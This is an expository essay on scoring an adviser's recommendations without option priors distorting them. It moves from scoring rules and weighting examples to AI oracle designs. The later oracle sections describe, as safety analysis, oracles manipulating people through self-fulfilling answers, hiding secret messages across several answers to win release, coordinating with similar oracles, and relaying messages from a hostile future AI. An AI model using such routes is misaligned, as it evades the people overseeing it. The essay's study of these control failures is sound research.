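# Asking an AI for the best option given an event, without letting the options' probabilities distort the answer

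## The question and how probabilities distort the answer

People consult advisers, such as AI systems, human experts or betting markets, to find out which of several courses of action, or options, would turn out best. In decision theory, each option can lead to various outcomes, each outcome has a value, and the option's expected value is the average of those values, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The asker, meaning the person or system that must choose, wants to know which option has the highest expected value.

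An AI system that learns from rewards and an expert who works for a fee both need some measure of how good their answers were. This is hard to measure because the asker takes only one option and never learns what the others would have yielded. Simple ways of scoring an adviser therefore leave out every case in which nobody took the option it recommended. The adviser's score then depends on how good the option is, but also on how often people take it and sometimes on how predictable the result is. An adviser that maximises such a score may recommend a mediocre option because people often take it, or a poor one because they rarely do.

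### The target

Write U for the value of the outcome and a for an option. The conditional expectation E[U | a] is the average of U across the cases in which the asker takes a. To compute it, add up U over those cases and divide by how many there are. In terms of probabilities:

E[U | a] = E[U × I(a)] / P(a)

Here I(a) equals one when the asker takes a and zero otherwise. P(a) is the option prior, the probability, before the adviser's answer has any influence, that the asker takes a. The target is the option with the largest E[U | a].

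Sometimes the asker cares only about cases in which an event E also happens. For example, a charity may want to know which project would do the most good if it receives a grant. The asker then wants the option with the largest E[U | a, E], the average of U across cases with both the option and the event.

Dividing by P(a) cancels the effect of how common an option is. Most of the problems discussed below come from scores that omit this division.

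### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a forecast based on the outcome. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls a scoring rule proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probabilities they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70 percent chance of rain. The Brier score, a common proper scoring rule, penalizes a forecast by the square of the gap between it and the outcome, with rain counting as one and no rain as zero. The forecaster expects an average penalty of 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.25 for a forecast of 0.9, so it is better to report the honest forecast. If the penalty were the gap itself, the average would be 0.42 for the honest forecast and only 0.30 for a forecast of certain rain, so the forecaster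 would exaggerate.

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) split the expected Brier penalty into a bias term and a variance term, (p − f)² + p(1 − p), where f is the forecast and p is the true probability. Honest reporting reduces the bias to zero but cannot change the variance, which accounts for all of the 0.21 in the rain example. This is harmless when someone else chooses the question, but a forecaster that chooses its own can lower its expected penalty by picking one with low variance.

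When the asker wants a single number, the right penalty depends on whether that number is, for example, a mean or a median. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset with three forecasters: a statistician who always gave the true mean, an optimist who always said 5, and a pessimist who always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07, compared with 22.73 for the optimist and 7.61 for the pessimist. But the pessimist did slightly better than the others on absolute error, and the optimist did best on relative error. Squared error suits forecasts of an expected value because it rewards giving the mean, whereas absolute error rewards giving the median.

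### Four treatments

A hospital has four treatments for one condition and rates each recovery from 0 to 10. The table gives each treatment's prior (the share of patients who get it), mean recovery, and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The last three columns come from the calculations that follow.

| Treatment | Prior | Mean | Variance | Prior × mean | Prior × shortfall from 10 | Prior × variance |
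|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 5 | 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| B | 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.001 | 4 | 4 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| D | 0.299 | 1 | 0 | 0.299 | 2.691 | 0 |

B is by far the best treatment. Its figures fit a drug that completely cures nine patients in ten and does nothing for the tenth. D consistently has almost no effect.

Suppose the adviser names a treatment for the next patient, and a doctor who has not seen the answer treats that patient as usual. The hospital scores the adviser if the two treatments match and otherwise gives a score of zero.

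The obvious reward is the recovery itself. The adviser's expected reward for naming option a is then P(a) × E[U | a], which is 3.0 for A and 0.9 for B, so it names A. At these priors, B would need a mean above 30 to overtake A, but the scale stops at 10. The expected reward is only the numerator in the formula for the target, without the denominator.

Suppose the hospital instead penalizes the adviser by the patient's shortfall from full recovery, 10 − U. The goal is the same, because reducing the shortfall means raising recovery. But the adviser now does best by naming C, with an expected penalty of 0.006, because doctors almost never give C and so the hospital almost never applies the penalty.

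Both rewards belong to a family that subtracts a constant k from the recovery, so the adviser's expected reward for naming a is P(a) × (E[U | a] − k). The adviser names A when k is zero, B once k passes 4.2, and C from about 9.05 upwards. If k lies between the best and second-best means, the adviser names the best option whatever the priors are, because only that option has a positive expected reward. But to set such a k, the hospital must already know roughly how good the best treatment is, which is much of what it wanted to find out.

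The hospital could also ask the adviser to name a treatment and forecast its value, then penalize the adviser by the squared error of the forecast if the doctor gives that treatment. The adviser does best to forecast honestly whichever treatment it names, so its expected penalty is P(a) × Var(U | a), which is zero for D, 0.004 for C, 0.9 for B and 2.4 for A. It therefore names D, the worst treatment, with an exactly correct forecast of a recovery of 1.

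Switching to another penalty suited to the mean does not help. Savage proved in 1971, as Gneiting reports, that under mild conditions every such penalty has the form φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x), where x is the forecast, y the outcome and φ a convex function, one that curves upwards. Squared error is the case φ(x) = x². These penalties are never negative, and an honest forecast of an outcome that never varies always receives a penalty of zero, so nothing can beat D.

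Subtracting U² from the squared error removes the variance. Gneiting notes that adding a term that depends only on the outcome leaves the best forecast unchanged. The expected penalty for an honest forecast becomes −P(a) × E[U | a]², which is −15 for A and −8.1 for B, so the adviser goes back to naming A.

### A further event

If the hospital always gives the treatment that the adviser names, the priors no longer matter, and rewarding the adviser according to the patient's recovery works as intended. The distortion returns if the hospital can score the answer only when a further event E occurs, such as the patient coming back for a check-up after six months. The expected reward is then P(E | a) × E[U | a, E], so P(E | a) distorts the answer as the prior did.

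Suppose 90 percent of patients come back after A, 40 percent after B, 5 percent after C and 80 percent after D, and the means in the table hold for those who do. Rewarding recovery gives 4.5 for A and 3.6 for B, so the adviser names A. Penalizing the shortfall gives 0.4 for B and 0.3 for C, so it names C. An expected reward favors treatments that bring patients back, and an expected penalty favors treatments that keep them away. If the doctor may also ignore the advice, the weight becomes P(a) × P(E | a).

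An event that depends on the outcome also changes what the score measures. For example, scoring forecasters only after disasters encourages them to predict disasters. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) compared a forecaster who had the best available information with an "extremist" who always added 2.5 to that forecast. Over all cases, the good forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. When only the largest 5 percent of observations were counted, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

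Gneiting proves more generally that multiplying a suitable penalty by a weight that depends on the outcome changes the forecaster's best report to the same quantity computed under a reweighted distribution. For example, if patients come back mainly when they are still ill, honest forecasts will describe those patients. An asker who wants E[U | a, E] gets the correct number for each option, and the only remaining problem is comparing the options, but an asker who wants E[U | a] gets the wrong numbers.

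### Taking an option and imposing it

So far, each treatment had a fixed mean outcome, and a doctor's reason for choosing it didn't matter. But the reasons for a choice are often related to the outcome. For example, doctors operate on the patients who need surgery most, and those patients do worse on average whatever treatment they get.

Suppose a disease has a mild and a severe form, and doctors can treat it with surgery (X) or tablets (Y). In world 1 the patient has the mild form. Doctors operate with probability 0.1 and prescribe tablets with probability 0.9. Surgery yields 6 points and tablets yield 5. In world 2 the patient has the severe form. Doctors operate with probability 0.9, surgery yields 2 points and tablets yield 1. Surgery is one point better in each world.

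Now suppose the adviser cannot tell which form the patient has and thinks the two equally likely. Picture 200 patients, 100 with each form. Surgery is given to 10 mild cases and 90 severe ones, with an average result of (10 × 6 + 90 × 2) / 100 = 2.4. The other 90 mild cases and 10 severe ones get tablets, with an average result of (90 × 5 + 10 × 1) / 100 = 4.6. By conditional expectation, tablets look far better than surgery. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

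The interventional expectation E[U | do(a)] is instead the average that would result if someone imposed the option, regardless of what would otherwise have led to it. Operating on all 200 patients would give (6 + 2) / 2 = 4, and giving them all tablets would give (5 + 1) / 2 = 3, so surgery correctly ranks higher. The difference between 2.4 and 4 is a selection effect, which arises because surgery tends to go to severe cases, not because of what surgery does for them.

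Decision theorists disagree about which number the asker should want. Evidential decision theory ranks options by conditional expectation, while causal decision theory ranks them by what choosing them would bring about. For a doctor treating a patient, the causal answer is plainly the useful one. Defenders of the evidential view can often reach the same verdict, because a doctor who knows why they are inclined to operate can condition on that reason. The difference between conditional expectations and causal effects also underlies the dispute over what prices mean in markets that cancel all bets on an option unless someone chooses that option.

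The two expectations agree when whatever determines the choice is unrelated to the circumstances that affect the outcome. Boeken and colleagues assume this for their main results, so that a forecast of the outcome given an action is also a forecast of the action's effect.

### Why no score of the bare answer works

The scores for the four treatments failed in different ways. The surgery example proves that if the adviser reports only the name of an option, no formula can always get the adviser to name the one with the best conditional expectation.

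The asker can choose any score S(r, o), where r is the adviser's answer and o is everything the asker later observes, including which option the patient received and how it turned out. The adviser's expected score for answering r is the sum of P(o) × S(r, o) over all possible observations. This sum is linear in the probabilities, so if the adviser thinks worlds 1 and 2 are equally likely, its expected score for each answer is the average of its expected scores in the two worlds.

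Suppose the score works in the pure cases. Then "surgery" has a higher expected score than "tablets" in both world 1 and world 2, so it also has a higher average score in the mixture, and the adviser says "surgery" there too. But the conditional expectations in the mixture are 2.4 for surgery and 4.6 for tablets, so the correct answer is "tablets". Any score that leads to the correct answer in both worlds therefore leads to the wrong one in the mixture. A constant score avoids the contradiction only by giving the adviser no reason to prefer any answer.

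A general theorem from research on eliciting properties of distributions covers this case. A property is elicitable if some score makes the correct report, and no other, optimal for every belief. For an elicitable property, the set of beliefs that share a correct report must be convex, meaning that if it contains two beliefs, it also contains every mixture of them. Gneiting and *The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023) both trace the theorem to unpublished work by Osband from 1985. Variance is a standard example of a property that fails this condition. A quantity that is always 0 has zero variance, as does one that is always 1, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 0.25.

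Gneiting states the theorem for numerical forecasts. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, prove it for reports of any kind, including just the name of an option. For each report, the expected score is a flat surface over the space of beliefs. The best achievable score is the upper envelope of these surfaces, so it curves upwards. A report is optimal exactly where its surface coincides with the envelope, and that region is always convex. The beliefs for which surgery has the better conditional expectation do not form a convex region, as the two worlds show.

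Many decisions don't have this problem. Frongillo and Kash mention someone who wants to know whether to carry an umbrella and has no use for a full distribution of rainfall. Scoring the bare answer works well here, because the umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, and the asker can work out afterwards how either choice would have gone. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) shows that virtually any decision problem of this sort yields a proper scoring rule, in which the forecaster's penalty is the loss from acting on the forecast. If the hospital could see how each patient would have done under every treatment, it could elicit the interventional answer by paying the adviser according to the result of the treatment the adviser named.

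*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) draws a similar boundary. Scoring a recommendation by its value against an external outcome makes honest advice optimal, whether or not anyone follows it. The usual reasoning about proper scores fails if the asker always follows the advice and sees only the chosen action's result, because the advice then affects what can be observed.

Asking for more than a name also helps. A conditional expectation is a ratio of two expectations, and Gneiting shows that such ratios are elicitable. In practice the hospital would collect a forecast for every treatment and apply squared error to whichever one the doctor gives. Writing f(a) for the forecast, the expected penalty is the sum over all options of

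P(a) × [Var(U | a) + (f(a) − E[U | a])²]

The variances remain, but the adviser can no longer choose among them. Its best reports are 5, 9, 4 and 1, so the hospital can identify B as the best option. In the surgery example, the adviser would report 2.4 and 4.6. These are honest answers to the conditional question, but an asker who wanted the causal answer would still be misled.

The priors still have some influence. The adviser loses 0.025 on average for a five-point error about C but 0.6 for a one-point error about A, so an adviser with limited effort will neglect C. The scheme also depends on the forecasts having no effect on which option the asker takes. A 2010 theorem of Othman and Sandholm, restated in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), rules out the usual kind of score for an asker who always takes the option with the best forecast.

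### Fixed selection probabilities

The reversal in the surgery example occurs only if doctors operate at different rates in the two worlds. If the hospital instead assigns treatments by lottery, with fixed and known probabilities q(a), mild and severe cases get surgery equally often. The conditional and interventional expectations are then equal, and an even mixture of the worlds gives 4 for surgery and 3 for tablets. The beliefs that favour surgery now form a convex set, which removes the obstacle.

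A workable score is easy to derive. When the lottery picks the option that the adviser named, pay U / q(a), and otherwise pay nothing. The expected payment is

q(a) × E[U | a] / q(a) = E[U | a]

If the lottery's probabilities match the priors in the table, a recovery of 9 earns the adviser 15 points under A, 90 under B and 9,000 under C. The larger scores make up for the lottery picking some treatments less often, so the expected totals are 5, 9, 4 and 1, and the adviser names B. Statisticians call this method inverse-probability weighting. It also fixes the shortfall score, because the weighted penalty averages 10 − E[U | a], which is lowest for B.

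Weighting does not fix the version in which the adviser names one treatment and forecasts its value. Dividing by q(a) removes the effect of the priors but leaves an expected penalty of Var(U | a), which favors treatments with predictable values, so D still scores best.

Without a lottery, the result depends on which probability the asker divides by. In the surgery example, doctors operate on half of all patients, and dividing by 0.5 gives surgery a value of 2.4, the conditional expectation. The hospital could instead divide by the surgery rate for each patient's form of the disease, which is 0.1 for mild cases and 0.9 for severe ones. Each mild case that leads to surgery then counts as 6 / 0.1 = 60, and each severe one counts as 2 / 0.9. The average over all patients is 3 + 1 = 4, the interventional expectation. To compute it, the hospital must know what the doctors were responding to.

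Boeken and colleagues credit the weighting method to Chen and others in 2011. They prove that it keeps a strictly proper rule strictly proper if every option has a positive probability and the asker knows those probabilities. They are less sure about an asker who has to estimate the probabilities, because an unbiased estimate of the weights may not exist. Division by the selection probability, q(a), is hard to avoid, since it appears in Frongillo and Kash's general formula for all the proper scores when the asker chooses by a rule announced in advance. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) extends the idea to markets. As long as the rule gives every option some chance, a forecaster expects the same payoff as from a separate, strictly proper market for each option.

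### What the weighting costs

Dividing by small numbers makes the score noisy. Let m be an option's mean and v its variance. The weighted payment is zero with probability 1 − q and U / q with probability q, so its average square is (v + m²) / q. Subtracting the square of its mean gives the variance of a single trial:

(v + m²) / q − m²

Dividing this number by n and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical size of the error in the average after n trials. To bring it down to 1 point on the ten-point scale, the hospital needs n to equal this number, which is 819 for B (90 / 0.1 − 81), 19,984 for C (20 / 0.001 − 16), 24 for A and 3 for D.

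Variation in B's results accounts for little of the number of trials B needs. Even if B produced a recovery of exactly 9 every time, the hospital would need 729 trials, because nine payments in ten would be zero and the tenth would be 90.

Self-normalising the estimate can save most of these trials. The plain method divides the weighted total by the number of trials, while the self-normalised version divides it by the sum of the weights. Khan and Ugander (2021) compare the two in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, using an example of ten units that all have the value 1. Nine have an even chance of appearing in the data, and the tenth has a chance of one in 100,000. If four of the common units appear, the plain estimate of the mean is 0.8. If the rare one appears as well, the plain estimate rises to about 10,000. The self-normalised estimate is 1 in both cases.

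For a single treatment with a fixed probability, self-normalising is the same as averaging over the patients who received it. The number of trials falls to roughly v / q, which is 90 for B and 4,000 for C. But the estimate is slightly biased in small samples, and it depends on the whole batch of trials, so the hospital cannot settle with the adviser after each patient.

Once the weights are in place, a shift in the score makes no difference on average, but in small samples the constant k from the four-treatment example matters again. If the lottery is run for only 100 patients, there is a 90 percent chance that C never comes up. Its weighted shortfall is then zero, so C looks better than B. *Learning Individualized Treatment Rules with Estimated Translated Inverse Propensity Score* (2020) describes the same weakness in software that learns treatment policies from physicians' past decisions.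 Adding a constant to the loss changes which policy minimises the weighted loss, and the learned policy ends up reflecting what the physicians did more than which treatments worked. Self-normalising removes the dependence on the constant.

Rare options also spoil the usual estimates of uncertainty. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), which tests such methods on banner advertising data, warns that confidence intervals become unreliable if the weights are very large relative to the number of samples. In 20,000 trials, the lottery would pick C for about 20 patients, each with a weight of 1,000.

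An asker who controls the lottery can do better by giving every treatment the same probability. At 0.25 each, the plain method needs 279 trials for B and 64 for C. But gathering this information leaves patients worse off, with an average recovery of 4.75 instead of the 9 they would have had on B.

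## An oracle scored only when its answer stays unread

A lottery with equal probabilities stops the option priors from distorting an adviser's answer, but using it for every choice leads to worse outcomes. The asker can follow the advice most of the time and hold the lottery only rarely. Suppose that in 99 cases out of 100, the hospital gives the treatment the adviser names. In the remaining case, it ignores the answer, draws one of the four treatments at random and scores the adviser. If the adviser names B, the average recovery is 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 4.75, or about 8.96, which is only 0.04 points lower than if the hospital always gave B.

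A proposal from AI safety research works in much the same way. It concerns oracles, which are AI systems confined to answering questions. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017, revised with O'Rorke in 2018), Armstrong described a "counterfactual oracle", which earns a score only if nobody reads its answer. He aimed to prevent manipulation, because an oracle rewarded for being right may do best with answers that make themselves true, such as a forecast of bankruptcy that frightens off a company's lenders.

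### Erasing the answer

A run of the counterfactual oracle has five steps:

1. The asker specifies a quantity F, such as a company's profit next year, precisely enough for an automatic system to measure it.
2. The oracle produces an answer o, which nobody can see yet.
3. A random device decides whether an erasure event E occurs. The probability is low, for example 1 percent.
4. If E does not occur, the oracle gets a reward of zero and its episode, the period in which it can earn rewards, ends. Only then does the asker read the answer.
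5. If E occurs, nobody ever reads the answer. The automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and pays the oracle a proper score S(F, o).

The expected reward is P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E]. The random device does not depend on the answer, so P(E) is the same for every o. An erased answer cannot affect F either. The oracle therefore does best to report E[F | E], the average of F when nobody reads the answer, even though somebody reads it in 99 runs out of 100.

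Armstrong tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6, while a public forecast of 10.5 would have been exactly right. The network learned only from erased forecasts. Its error on those fell, but its error on public forecasts never dropped below a certain level, because it was forecasting what profits would be if no one read the forecast.

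*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the safety argument with diagrams whose arrows show what affects what. It treats the erasure as a coin toss between two modes. In "read mode" the reward is always zero, so no arrow leads to it. In "reward mode" nobody reads the answer, so no arrow leads from the answer to the world. Either way, the oracle can't raise its reward by changing the world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a single diagram that shows the real and counterfactual worlds side by side.

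### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks its answer from a list the asker supplies. People read every answer, and the reward depends on what happens afterwards. The list protects people by limiting how much an answer can convey. Naming one item out of a million takes about 20 bits, which leaves little room for a persuasive message, although Armstrong concedes that nobody knows how short a dangerous message could be.

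Since people read the answer, it can change which answer is right. Armstrong therefore recommends questions that are "top answer preserving". Let R(o) be the reward for answer o, and let ∅ mean that the oracle gives no answer. A question is top answer preserving if the same item on the list maximises both

E[R(o) | ∅] and E[R(o) | o]

The first is what o would earn on average if nobody heard an answer, and the second is what o would earn if the oracle announced o. An announcement is allowed to change how well an item does, as long as the same item comes first either way.

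Another of Armstrong's experiments shows how a question can fail this test. When nobody hears an answer, company A makes an average profit of 23, B makes 22, C makes 21 and so on. Publicly naming a company adds 10 to its profit if its letter is in an odd place in the alphabet, such as A, C or E, and subtracts 10 otherwise. If A is on the list, it is the most profitable whether or not anyone hears the answer. If the list begins with B and C, B is the most profitable when nobody hears the answer. But publicly naming B cuts its profit to 12, while naming C raises C's to 31, so an oracle rewarded for picking the most profitable company names C. Armstrong considers questions worst when naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely, because the oracle then determines the outcome more than it describes it.

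### A million safety projects

In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask either kind of oracle. His own example was a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects. To use the counterfactual oracle, the funder commits that if an erasure occurs, they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare them. The funder then asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat a random rival.

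It is easier to see why the teams must be random in a simpler version, where the funder draws only one project and rewards the oracle with its value U if the oracle named it. The expected reward for naming project a is

P(E) × P(a | E) × E[U | a, E]

Erasure makes P(E) equal for all answers, but it doesn't equalize P(a | E), the project's prior when nobody reads the answer. The random draw sets this prior to one in a million for every project, so the project with the highest expected value has the highest expected reward. Like the hospital's lottery, the draw also removes selection effects.

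Suppose the funder chooses as usual after an erasure. A well-known project worth 3 might have a 1 percent chance of being funded, and an obscure one worth 9 might have a 1 in 100,000 chance. Leaving out the common factor P(E), the expected rewards for naming them are 0.03 and 0.00009. The oracle's expected reward is therefore over 300 times as large if it names the well-known project, even though nobody can read its answer and so it can't manipulate anyone.

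Comparing two teams, as Armstrong suggests, also changes the oracle's target from expected value to the chance of beating a rival. Suppose most projects are worth 5, one is always worth 6, and another has a 10 percent chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worthless. The last has the highest expected value, 10, but it beats a typical rival only one time in ten, so the oracle names the project worth 6. A funder who cares about expected value should set the oracle's reward equal to the value of the project it names.

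If the oracle must also forecast the value of the project it names, squared error still favours predictable projects, just as it led the hospital's adviser to name treatment D. Armstrong's paper contains a score that avoids this. It uses a function g that is increasing and strictly convex:

S = g(o) + (U − o) × g′(o)

An honest forecast scores g(E[U | a]) on average, whatever the variance. Because g is increasing, an honest forecast for the best project has the highest average score. Armstrong proposed this score for questions about which value a variable is most likely to take and how likely that value is. It also works for choosing a project, because the draw multiplies every project's expected score by the same factor, one in a million.

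The funder supports both the team that the low-bandwidth oracle names and a team chosen at random, and rewards the oracle if its pick does better. Every run then produces a score, but the reward barely separates the top teams. If the ranking were certain, the best team would always beat a random rival, and the thousandth-best would do so 99.9 percent of the time. William_S's entry, which shared the low-bandwidth prize according to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), used the same kind of comparison. The oracle picks a line of criticism of an AI safety plan, and researchers spend equal time on it and on a random alternative.

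### A penalty of minus infinity

One entry in the contest describes how to turn any low-bandwidth oracle into a counterfactual one. After an erasure, the asker draws an item from the list at random. The oracle gets the usual reward, R(o), if it named that item, and minus infinity otherwise. According to the entry, the asker would almost never have to work out R(o), and could build a long answer from short ones by asking many oracles in turn, stopping at the first erasure. With a 1 percent chance of erasure, the asker would receive ten answers in a row about 90 percent of the time.

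The penalty defeats the purpose. If the list has n items, the expected reward for naming o, given an erasure, is

(1/n) × E[R(o)] + (1 − 1/n) × (−∞) = −∞

This is true of every answer on any list with at least two items, so the oracle has no reason to prefer the best one. An idealised oracle could compare the chances of an infinite loss first and use R(o) to break ties, which would restore the right ranking. A system that learns from average rewards can't do this, because one infinite loss makes the average infinitely negative whatever the other rewards are.

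With a finite penalty c, the expected reward becomes

(1/n) × E[R(o)] − (1 − 1/n) × c

The second term is the same for every answer, so the best option wins again. Any finite c will do, including zero.

Large penalties are still unwise. Suppose the list has 1,000 items, and one option always yields 9 while another always yields 5. Their expected rewards differ by 0.004 whatever the penalty. But a penalty of 1,000 raises the standard deviation of the reward for naming the better option from about 0.28 to about 32, so the oracle would need far more runs to learn the difference.

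A penalty can also bring back the distortion if some options are drawn more often than others. Penalising every miss by c has the same effect as adding c to the reward for every match, and, as with the hospital's scores, that shift favours the options drawn more often. Suppose one option is worth 3 and is drawn 2 percent of the time, while another is worth 9 and is drawn 1 percent of the time. With no penalty, the better option has the higher average score, 0.09 to 0.06, but with a penalty of 10 the worse one does, 0.26 to 0.19, leaving out a loss of 10 common to both.

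Another entry applies a uniform draw to questions with checkable answers. After an erasure, the asker generates a random text of n bits and rewards the oracle if the text is correct and matches the oracle's answer. The entry allows for a probability p that the random text persuades people to release the oracle, which would earn the oracle the maximum reward. A correct answer has an expected reward of 1/2ⁿ + p, and any other answer has p. The oracle gains nothing from giving a persuasive answer, because p is the same whatever it answers.

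### Carrying out the recommendation

In Wei Dai's entry "Consequentialist", the oracle picks the course of action with the best consequences from a list written by people. The asker carries it out, and a group of judges later rewards the oracle according to how good the consequences were. This design uses neither erasure nor a lottery. The expected reward for naming o is E[R(o) | o].

Familiar options have no advantage when the oracle is rewarded by outcome in this way, because the asker carries out whichever option it names. Every run also produces a score for the oracle's answer, whereas a lottery over a million projects with a 1 percent chance of erasure would produce one in only one run in 100 million. The score includes any effect of the recommendation itself, such as the staff a project attracts once an oracle has endorsed it, which is useful to an asker who intends to follow the advice.

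But the oracle's reward now depends on what happens to the world and to the judges. In the discussion of the contest, one commenter imagined that a hostile AI is about to emerge and that one of the listed actions would stop it. If the hostile AI would give the oracle the maximum reward, the oracle gets more reward by recommending a different action. The short list limits what the oracle can communicate, but a few bits are enough to choose among major courses of action. The asker also has to carry out the poor recommendations that an oracle makes while it is still learning.

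### Rare feedback

The most obvious practical objection to the lottery is that the asker scores a given answer in only one run in 100 million, especially when each run takes a year. A shorter list and more frequent erasures make scoring much more frequent. With 100 projects and a 10 percent chance of erasure, the asker scores a given answer about once in 1,000 runs.

Armstrong also lets the counterfactual oracle answer many questions at once, so the funder could collect a forecast for every project, and the hospital one for every treatment. The system then gets feedback from every erasure, which happens in one run in 100, and what it learns about one project may improve its forecasts for similar ones.

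A contest entry about choosing among a million experiments gets feedback from every run without erasing everything. The oracle ranks all the experiments, and a computer program picks three at random for people to carry out. Experts rank the three before seeing the oracle's order, and the oracle is rewarded if the two rankings agree. The program then reveals the oracle's top ten in random order. The people running the experiments cannot favour the oracle's choice because they don't know it. Ten names out of a million can carry about 178 bits, compared with 20 for a single name, so the design has less of the protection that a low-bandwidth oracle provides.

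*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) uses no real erasures. The erasures happen only in the "planning world", a model that the oracle uses to work out its answer. This avoids the drawbacks of lotteries, but the answer is then only as good as the model's representation of a world where nobody reads the answer.

### Runs that influence each other

A counterfactual oracle's answers, even those that are read, also depend on what the asker does after an erasure, so Armstrong warns against immediately asking the question again. Suppose the funder responds to an erasure by consulting a second oracle and follows its advice unless that is erased too. The first oracle then does best by naming whatever the second will name, since that project has a 99 percent chance of funding. This is harmless if a second erasure leads to a random draw, because the second oracle still does best by naming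 the best project. But if the funder keeps asking until an answer isn't erased, the draw never takes place. Any project of positive value can then be a stable answer, as long as each oracle predicts that the next will name it.

In the comments on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post announcing the design, a reader suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers will go unread too. Armstrong replied that for n questions this has a probability of εⁿ, where ε is the chance that one answer is erased. If ε is 1 percent, the chance of three erasures in a row is one in a million, and the oracle's answers would describe a very strange world with a frustrated asker. He preferred to make erasures rarer.

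Several oracles can also exploit a shared reward. Armstrong imagines 100 doors with a prize behind one. One low-bandwidth oracle gives the first digit of the door's number and another gives the second. Each digit can carry three bits of a secret message, so together the oracles can send six. Since the asker needs both digits before opening a door, neither oracle gets its reward until the message is complete. Armstrong proposes splitting the task into steps that the asker can check separately, and rewarding each oracle before consulting the next.

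That remedy assumes oracles influence each other only through their answers. Another reader of *Oracle paper* pointed out that an oracle might treat its own answer as evidence of what similar oracles have already done. If it gives an answer that would help free other oracles, it may conclude that earlier oracles probably did the same and that its own release is more likely.

The contest also exposed a risk from the world where the answer goes unread. An oracle that predicts long texts from that world might reproduce a message that a future hostile AI would write there. If different oracles predict overlapping periods, such messages could travel back step by step from the distant future. Armstrong gave a contributor called cousin_it $150 for finding this "bucket chain" flaw. The discussion produced a partial fix, which is to stop using oracles for N days after an erasure if the run looks N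 days ahead. An answer that names one of a million projects leaves far less room for such messages than a whole text does.

### What training selects

All of this assumes that the oracle's only goal is to maximize its score in the current erased run. When a reader asked whether Armstrong was just assuming the AI would "play nice", Armstrong answered that its designers choose the reward and can limit it to one episode. But designers who train a neural network choose only the rewards it receives in training, and the network may learn some other goal that earned the same rewards.

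Paul Christiano raised this problem in the contest discussion. He argued that one has to show that training will find a system that doesn't manipulate people, not just that a system seeking high rewards would have no reason to. Another participant, evhub, thought that most goal-directed systems that emerge from training would have goals that extend beyond the erased case. He considered subtracting the other oracles' average loss from each oracle's own, so that they could not all gain by cooperating. But he noted that the subtracted term does not depend on the answer in question, so gradient descent, the usual training method, would make the same changes with or without it. Training therefore cannot distinguish an oracle whose goal covers one run from an oracle whose goal covers all of them. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* makes a similar point about oracles that learn from historical data.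 Several policies can fit the data equally well, but some then predict the real world while others predict a counterfactual one.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to remove the pressure from training. Their predictor learns from fixed data, and the consequences of its published answers never affect its training, not even through the choice of which version to keep. They prove that the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. They argue that both numbers should be small, but the theorem does not establish this. The approach needs no erasures, but it also has no lottery, so if the fixed data come from people's ordinary choices, they still contain few examples of rare options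 and may reflect selection effects.

### Answers about the wrong world

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the condition "assuming I never learn this answer" is false as soon as somebody reads the answer. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, even a perfect counterfactual oracle has answered a question about a situation the reader is not in.

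Much of this difficulty disappears for someone choosing among options if the oracle forecasts each option's outcome separately. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a government that introduces social distancing only if the oracle forecasts many infections. Distancing then prevents those infections, so the forecast proves false. A forecast of few infections also proves false, because the government doesn't introduce distancing and many people are infected. But the oracle can correctly forecast many infections without distancing and few with it. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of option, which isn't the case for a project that benefits from the favorable forecast itself.

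Bengio and colleagues handle such cases by treating the published answer as an intervention, so their predictor can estimate what would happen if people read a particular forecast. Several forecasts may be self-fulfilling, in which case a separate program chooses among them by rules that people can inspect.

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range fixed by a mathematical rule, so that it cannot choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. In his example, a founder's chance of success depends on what the oracle tells her and her investors, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if announced. Without any forecast, her chance is 0.4. Announcing 0.4 would lower it to about 0.31, announcing 0.31 would lower it to about 0.23, and further forecasts would bring it closer to 0.1. In the simplest case, the range lies between the chance without a forecast and the value that repeated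 forecasts approach, which here gives 0.1 to 0.4. This requires that announcing a range never leads to a chance outside those that announcing its individual values would produce. Even then, the ranges may not settle which option is best. If a second venture had a range from 0.3 to 0.6, the two would overlap, and the founder would still have to decide between them.

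## Asking a predictor what was done, given success

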